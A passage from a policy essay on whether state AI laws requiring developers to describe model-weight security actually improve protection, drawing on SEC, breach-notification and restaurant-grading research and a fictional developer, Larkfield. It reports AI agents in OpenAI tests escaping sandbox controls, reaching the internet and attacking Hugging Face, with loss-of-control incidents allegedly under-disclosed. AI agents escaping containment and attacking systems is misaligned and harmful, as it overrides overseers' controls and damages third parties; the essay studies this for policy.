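The Institute based the two best ratings on survey answers from Anthropic and xAI, which said that most of their safeguards were fully operational. Google DeepMind's lower rating may mean that its safeguards were incomplete, or only that it gave the Institute less information. The table is therefore a poor guide to which company's weights are hardest to steal.

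The other ratings are similarly limited because they grade documents. A company with excellent security and one bland paragraph about it would score worse than a company with a detailed plan it had barely begun to carry out. Ratings can show that Google DeepMind names the kinds of attackers it plans for and OpenAI mostly doesn't, but not which company's weights would be easier for a criminal syndicate to steal.

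### Complaints and enforcement

There is no publicly known penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 over how a developer protects its model weights. The closest cases concern other safeguards and other laws.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages research, and OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

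A dispute over weights could easily go the same way, although this one had nothing to do with theft. When a promise is ambiguous, the developer will offer the narrower reading, and it can wait to publish that reading until the day it needs it. OpenAI could do the same with "multi-party approval" in its current framework.

A much larger case began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. The case centres on a July test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about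 700 AI agents attacking the platform for two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Xinhua lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has reported any. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, considers the narrower SB 53 a mistake.

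Under the older laws, Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them, remedies that SB 53 does not expressly provide. The fines under the older laws are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

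SB 53 might still have applied through OpenAI's own framework. About six weeks before the attack, the company had published that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that it runs models in isolation and limits what they can send out. The models then got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI had not done what its framework described. OpenAI could answer that the isolation existed but the models got past it, and that "by default" allows for exceptions. OpenAI's answer looks stronger on the published facts, because the company had promised to use a sandbox but had not promised that models could not escape it.

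The same reasoning would apply if a thief stole OpenAI's weights by defeating its encryption and access controls.

### How California would find out

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to go further, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". It predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues describe the act more favourably, as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The two accounts are compatible because the state can investigate a claim it doubts, but it has no routine inspections that would give it reason to doubt one.

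The case against OpenAI followed the pattern the critics predicted. The attack was public knowledge before California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September. On 30 September the state served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law.

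The subpoena did not settle matters quickly. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is the state's claim, and no court has ruled on the dispute. If it is accurate, the attorney general had trouble getting a full account of a publicly known attack. A secret theft of weights, which the developer itself may not have noticed, would be much harder to investigate.

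## Does disclosure raise protection?

A developer can comply with the state laws without improving its security. The laws therefore protect weights only if having to publish a description leads developers to do more than they otherwise would. This effect can't yet be measured directly, because California's disclosure requirement is less than a year old and outsiders have no reliable measure of any developer's security before or after it began. The best evidence comes from older laws that made companies disclose other things.

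### The argument and its premises

The claim that disclosure raises protection rests on five premises:

1. Readers can tell strong security from weak by reading the descriptions.
2. The descriptions are true, and someone can check them.
3. Some reader has the power to reward good security or punish bad security.
4. A developer under that pressure finds it cheaper to improve its security than to promise less or write more vaguely.
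5. Publication helps defenders more than it helps thieves.

If any of the first four premises is completely false, pressure from readers can't improve security. The fifth concerns a side effect that could cancel the gain. An argument with five premises can be weak even when each one is plausible. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8^5).

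*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) makes a similar point about disclosure laws in general. It reviews research on loan terms, medical consent, contracts and other areas, and concludes that mandatory disclosure regularly fails. It argues that disclosure works only if lawmakers, companies and readers all succeed at a long series of difficult tasks. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

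Much of their case concerns ordinary people who cannot absorb all the information when they have to choose a mortgage or a cancer treatment. That matters little for weight security, where the readers include attorneys general, security researchers and rival companies. Their argument about the number of steps still applies.

Three older disclosure duties each test some of the premises. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has required listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Breach-notification laws, which California introduced in 2002 and every other state later copied, require companies to tell people when someone has accessed their personal data without authorization. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window.

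| Duty | What readers get | Who makes the judgement | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | A description of the developer's practices | The developer | Mainly the attorney general |
| SEC cybersecurity rule | A description of how the company manages risk | The company | Investors and the SEC |
| Breach notification | News that a breach has occurred | The company | People whose data it exposed and, in some states, regulators |
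| Restaurant grades | A letter grade | County inspectors | Diners |

The SEC's rule is the closest match to the state AI laws, because it also asks companies for a description in their own words.

### Telling strong security from weak

*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed 3,440 of the descriptions that companies filed in the first year of the SEC's rule. It measured each description's length, redundancy and specificity, using the density of named roles, systems and quantities to measure specificity. A typical description ran to about 700 words, about 60% of them redundant.

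Neither a past cyberattack nor a material weakness in a company's IT controls was significantly related to any of the three measures. Companies with these problems should have written differently from the rest if the descriptions reflected the quality of their security. Larger companies wrote longer, more specific descriptions, and companies tended to imitate others in their industry.

The descriptions may still be useful despite these results. A company may have repaired its defences after an attack. The three measures also capture style better than content, so an expert comparing two descriptions might still see which company was better protected. The rule also produced new information. The typical company kept what it already published about cyber threats and added 29 sentences, mostly about how it manages those threats and who oversees the work.

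Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, studied 61 listed American companies that had suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. They extracted 7,681 cybersecurity statements from the companies' annual reports and sorted them by subject. Only 18% of the companies had named ransomware as a risk before they were attacked.

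The study also checked whether companies that had described their precautions before an attack were more likely to call the damage immaterial. Of the 19 companies that called it immaterial, ten (53%) had described precautions beforehand, compared with 20 of the other 42 (48%). These shares are too close to show any relationship. But every company in the sample was a victim, so the study can't show whether companies that describe their precautions suffer fewer attacks.

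Frontier developers are easier to study because there are so few of them. An expert can read a dozen frameworks closely, which hardly anyone would do with 3,440 company filings. Even so, readers can't tell from the current frameworks whose weights would be harder to steal.

### Checking the descriptions

County inspectors in Los Angeles visit each restaurant about twice a year, usually at random, and issue a grade card in a standard format. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the county introduced the cards. Scores rose by about 5%, and admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

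The fall in illness mattered partly because it supported the result on scores. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, which would have raised scores without any change in the kitchens. The fall in hospitalizations suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner.

That evidence is now in doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, expanded the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the cards were introduced, so illness was already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall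 in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. But without the hospital data, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) describes research that found similar problems elsewhere, with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

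A description of weight security is even harder to check. The developer writes it, and no state requires an independent check until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Food poisoning shows up in hospital admissions within days, but a developer may never discover that someone has copied its weights. If every framework promised stronger security next year, outsiders would have no independent figures to show whether thieves were succeeding less often.

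Incident reports could fill part of that gap, but they depend on companies' own judgement. In the annual reports that Adams and Moore examined, a quarter of the companies never mentioned ransomware, although an independent database listed them all as victims. Among the fourteen companies that gave a figure for their losses, the median was $17.9 million for those that called the incident immaterial and $44.5 million for those that did not. The difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

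The SEC now separately requires companies to report material incidents on a faster schedule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), 41 companies reported incidents to the SEC after April 2024, 15 in the mandatory category and 26 in a voluntary one. Some of the voluntarily reported incidents were no doubt minor, but the company makes the first judgement about how serious an incident is, just as an AI developer first decides whether a theft meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

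### Readers who can act

Diners who see a B for hygiene in a restaurant's window can eat somewhere else. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Jin and Leslie found that after the cards were introduced, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Breach notification laws help people protect themselves, because someone who learns that a company has lost their data can freeze their credit or close an account. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission to compare states before and after they adopted these laws, controlling for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes over time. They found that from 2002 to 2009 the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

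In an earlier draft, which put the figure at 5.7%, Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could work. Consumers who receive a notice take precautions, and companies improve their security to avoid having to send one. The estimate combines the two effects.

Of these two effects, only better security at companies would protect model weights. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not have protected itself by reading the developer's framework. So even if the 6.1% figure is right, it probably overstates how much a similar law would improve companies' security.

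The figure may also be wrong. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found that the laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches. It also found no lasting fall in the misuse of data after a breach, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in identity theft. But Romanosky and colleagues point out that counting breaches can mislead, because a law that makes companies report them increases the number on record even if the true number is falling.

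Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests that the results may conflict because state laws differ, including in whom companies must notify. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states. A basic duty to notify consumers reduced reports of identity theft by roughly 3% to 5%, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. But reports rose by about 5% where the law made companies disclose even breaches they considered low-risk.

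Kesari concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators have an important role. That favours the EU's approach, in which the AI Office receives a detailed account of a developer's security and can act if the protection is inadequate. California's attorney general can also read a developer's framework, but cannot fine the developer simply because the security it describes is weak.

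Investors have power over companies, but they seem to pay little attention to descriptions of security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 1,204 of the new SEC descriptions and found no effect of their length, redundancy or specificity on share prices or trading volumes. Financial analysts did not ask noticeably more about cybersecurity on calls with company executives. The evidence covers only one year, and investors may already have learned what they needed from reports of actual incidents. Even attentive investors care mainly about what a theft would cost the company.

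### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose a theft of weights would cost Larkfield, the invented developer, $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $9 billion, perhaps through cyberattacks. The chance of a theft is 10% a year, and Larkfield could halve it by spending another $200 million a year on security. That would save Larkfield an expected $50 million a year, which is less than it would spend. But it would save society as a whole, including Larkfield, an expected $500 million a year, which is well above the $200 million spent.

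Economists call the $9 billion an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Publishing a description of Larkfield's security changes none of these numbers. Larkfield already knows how good its security is, and investors who learned the figures would probably tell it to save the $200 million. Disclosure addresses a separate problem, that outsiders know less than the company does. Adams and Moore also list externalities and unequal information as separate reasons why companies spend too little on security.

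Information can still help if it leads someone to make the company pay. Breach-notification laws do this modestly, since a company may have to write to every victim, run a call centre, replace bank cards and pay for credit monitoring, and the bill grows with the number of victims. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* argues that this forces companies to deal with the true costs of a breach.

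Under the state AI laws, a theft of weights has no comparable consequence for the developer, which has no victims to notify and need not report a theft that injures nobody. Larkfield might lose sales to a competitor that used a stolen copy, but it would face that risk without any disclosure law.

The harm to outsiders depends on what the thief takes. In the debate over personal data, some critics argued that the externality was small because businesses, including banks and shops, already bore most of the cost of identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues cite surveys that put the businesses' share at about 90%. The theft of a model useful only for office work might also hurt mainly its developer. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm could fall on strangers, and the gap between what the developer would choose to spend and what it should spend is much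 wider.

### The cheapest response

Some evidence suggests that disclosure laws lead companies to improve their security. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after states passed breach-notification laws. Shareholders also accepted a lower return for holding these companies' shares, which suggests they thought the companies had become less risky. The effect was weaker among companies that were already managing the risk, as the leading AI developers may be.

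Murciano-Goroff (2019), *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tracked the web server software of 213,810 companies and compared those based in California with those elsewhere, before and after California's 2002 law. Companies that used older server software were more likely to suffer a breach, so the software's age is a reasonable measure of security. The law led Californian companies to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or about ten days newer on average by one estimate in the study.

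Murciano-Goroff calls this effect modest. It was greater among larger companies, and companies with the most popular websites moved to software about a month newer. This is mildly encouraging for weight security because the state AI laws apply to large companies. But updating a web server is cheap and routine compared with the measures that would keep out a criminal syndicate, such as overhauling how researchers use weights.

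Breach-notification laws also leave companies few ways to avoid the duty to notify. A company can prevent the breach or, in many states, encrypt the data so that losing it doesn't trigger the duty. Earlier research that Murciano-Goroff describes found that companies encrypted more where the law made this exception. This improved security to some extent, but it did not solve the whole problem. Kesari found about 10% fewer reports of identity theft where states applied the duty to encrypted data as well.

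An AI developer can more easily meet a duty to describe its practices by promising less. Under the SEC's rule, companies with greater exposure to litigation wrote shorter and less specific descriptions, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen interpret as a legal defence. Their result is a correlation, and litigation was not the only influence on how companies wrote. But the motive to promise less should be stronger under the state AI laws, because a developer must do what its framework says, and an attorney general could accuse it of breaking any specific promise.

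### What the penalty is worth

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. For a restaurant in Los Angeles, getting an A hygiene grade instead of a B was worth 5% of revenue. As a share of revenue, that is 25 times the maximum fine for one violation by the smaller developer and 2,500 times the maximum for the larger one.

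The expected penalty is lower still, because the state may never find or prove the violation. Multiplying the maximum fine by the chance of detection gives these figures for a single violation:

| Chance that the state detects and proves it | $1 million maximum | $3 million maximum (repeat violations in New York and Illinois) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
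| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million |

There is no agreed price for reaching SL3, but a mock attack on the scale of the criminal syndicate RAND describes could cost about $1 million. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises such a test every year. If Larkfield skips it, it saves $1 million and runs a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, an expected cost of $100,000. The expected fine would offset the saving only if a court counted the lapse as at least ten violations, or if Larkfield was certain to be caught.

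More ambitious measures cost far more than these fines. OpenAI's new monitoring added about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it monitored, which would add $20 million to a $100 million computing bill. Nevo estimated that a full-scale SL5 site would cost tens of billions of dollars, and even $10 billion is 10,000 times California's maximum fine.

Higher fines would not solve the problem, because Larkfield can also withdraw its promise. Suppose that amending the framework would cost $200,000 in lawyers' time and bad publicity. Larkfield then has three choices:

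- **Keep the promise:** $1 million a year for the test.
- **Break it:** an expected $100,000, at a 10% chance of detection.
- **Withdraw it:** $200,000.

Under California's current maximum fine, Larkfield's cheapest option is to break its promise. If the legislature raised the maximum to $100 million, breaking it would cost an expected $10 million, so Larkfield would withdraw the promise instead and still not run the test. The proposed FRONTIER Act's fines, which could grow by up to $1 million a day, would have the same effect unless federal regulations required the test.

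A large enough fine can stop a developer from breaking a promise, but the developer will keep the promise only if withdrawing it is also expensive. The cheapest option is never to make the promise. If Larkfield honestly describes weak security and promises nothing better, it has broken no rule, so its expected penalty is zero however well the state detects violations.

Real developers don't always choose the cheapest option. Their staff may care about safety, and they may want to keep a promise for its own sake. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run in August 2026 to meet its Preparedness Framework. But the document it published to comply with California's law omits that framework's strongest promise, to halt development. The calculation would predict this omission, but that doesn't prove that fear of enforcement was the reason for it.

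### Whether publication helps thieves

Before the SEC adopted its rule, business groups warned that detailed descriptions would show attackers how companies protect themselves. The SEC responded by letting companies leave out technical details if disclosing them could impede their response to incidents. Haapamäki and Sihvonen take the concern seriously. In most areas, a company that discloses very little may have something to hide, but in cybersecurity it may be withholding details that would help attackers.

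The business groups were making a prediction, because no company had yet filed a description under the rule. How much a thief would gain depends on how detailed the description is. Knowing that a developer encrypts its weights would help little, since any competent thief would assume it. Knowing the exact settings of its alarms would help much more, but the state laws already let a developer redact them.

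Any disclosure that lets the public identify the developer with the weakest security also lets thieves identify it. Adams and Moore describe attackers shifting towards companies that appear easier to attack. If five developers have similar models and one has much worse security, a published comparison could lead every thief to target that one. The other four might be safer, but a model stolen from the fifth would be just as dangerous as one stolen from them.

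However, a developer has a strong reason to fix a weakness that it knows everyone can see. The most capable thieves also need a published framework least. An intelligence service that can put a hundred people on an operation for a year can investigate a developer's defences directly, and can probably learn more that way. Criminals with fewer resources may gain more from publication, but so do regulators and customers who would otherwise know almost nothing about those defences. The current frameworks describe security only in general terms, so they probably don't help thieves much. They probably don't help defenders much either, because RAND has already published more detailed advice.

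A trusted tester could tell the public which class of attacker a developer withstood without revealing details that would help a thief. The results would still identify the weakest developer, so the tester might give that developer time to improve before publishing its result. Alternatively, developers could give a full account only to a regulator, as signatories of the EU's Code do. That keeps the details from most thieves, but it also prevents researchers and journalists from checking whether the regulator is doing its job.

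### Reputation and other pressures

Supporters of disclosure can reply that damage to a developer's reputation could cost it much more than the fine. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found a 0.6% fall in a company's share price on the day it disclosed a privacy breach. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine. But the fall was short-lived, and shareholders lose little if the price soon recovers.

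Customers may not punish companies much for breaches either. Breach-notification laws are supposed to work mainly by making companies protect their reputation and the demand for their products, but *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the laws' effectiveness as far from settled. A 2020 study of 43 companies by FDD, a Washington think tank, found that measures of brand familiarity and power rose by 13% to 22% after an average-sized breach but fell by 14% to 18% after 11 of the largest breaches. A catastrophic theft of weights might therefore badly hurt a developer's reputation, while a quieter one might not.

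All of this evidence concerns breaches that the public already knew about. A framework that describes mediocre security gives journalists much less to write about. Reputation can work better when the public has a simple measure of quality. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. Posting grades still improved hygiene significantly. This suggests that reputation alone is not enough, and that a clear grade from an outside inspector can strengthen its effect.

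A developer also has its own reasons to protect its weights, which may have cost a great deal to train and which a rival could use. This motive is probably stronger than any fine in the state laws, but it would exist without disclosure, so it doesn't show that disclosure raises protection. It also extends only to the developer's own losses, so a developer would reasonably spend a lot to keep its weights from a competitor but might spend much less to keep them from a small terrorist group that would never take its customers.

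Governments could apply more pressure as customers. A developer that stood to lose a $100 million government contract would have a hundred times as much at stake as under California's maximum fine. A government can also inspect a supplier's security in confidence and refuse to buy if it is inadequate, which most readers of a framework cannot do. It could use a published framework to decide what to ask about. But most of the pressure would come from the contract rather than the disclosure, and the contract may protect only the systems that the government pays to use. The developer could keep its newest weights somewhere else.

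Whistleblowers also strengthen the argument, because they make violations easier to detect. If protecting them raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the expected fine in California would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. A published framework helps whistleblowers if it is specific, because they can compare its promises with what they see at work. A violation is much harder to show if the framework promises only "appropriate" controls.

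Finally, disclosure may help legislatures write stronger rules. To require reasonable security, a legislature needs to know what careful developers already do, and frameworks provide some of that information. Disclosure may also make companies better organised. A company that has to name the person in charge of securing its weights, for example, may find that it has not given anyone the job. Industry experts consulted by Haapamäki and Sihvonen thought the main value of the SEC's rule was that it made companies formalise their internal documentation.

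Breach-notification laws partly developed this way. States later added provisions, including the duty to notify regulators, which Kesari found especially effective. But Kesari warns that a federal law limited to the basic duty would probably achieve little and might prevent states from trying anything better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider go further and argue that mandatory disclosure drives out better regulation. In California and New York, a duty to describe security replaced a binding standard that the legislature had already passed.

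Los Angeles County, by contrast, had inspected restaurants for years before it required them to post the results in their windows.
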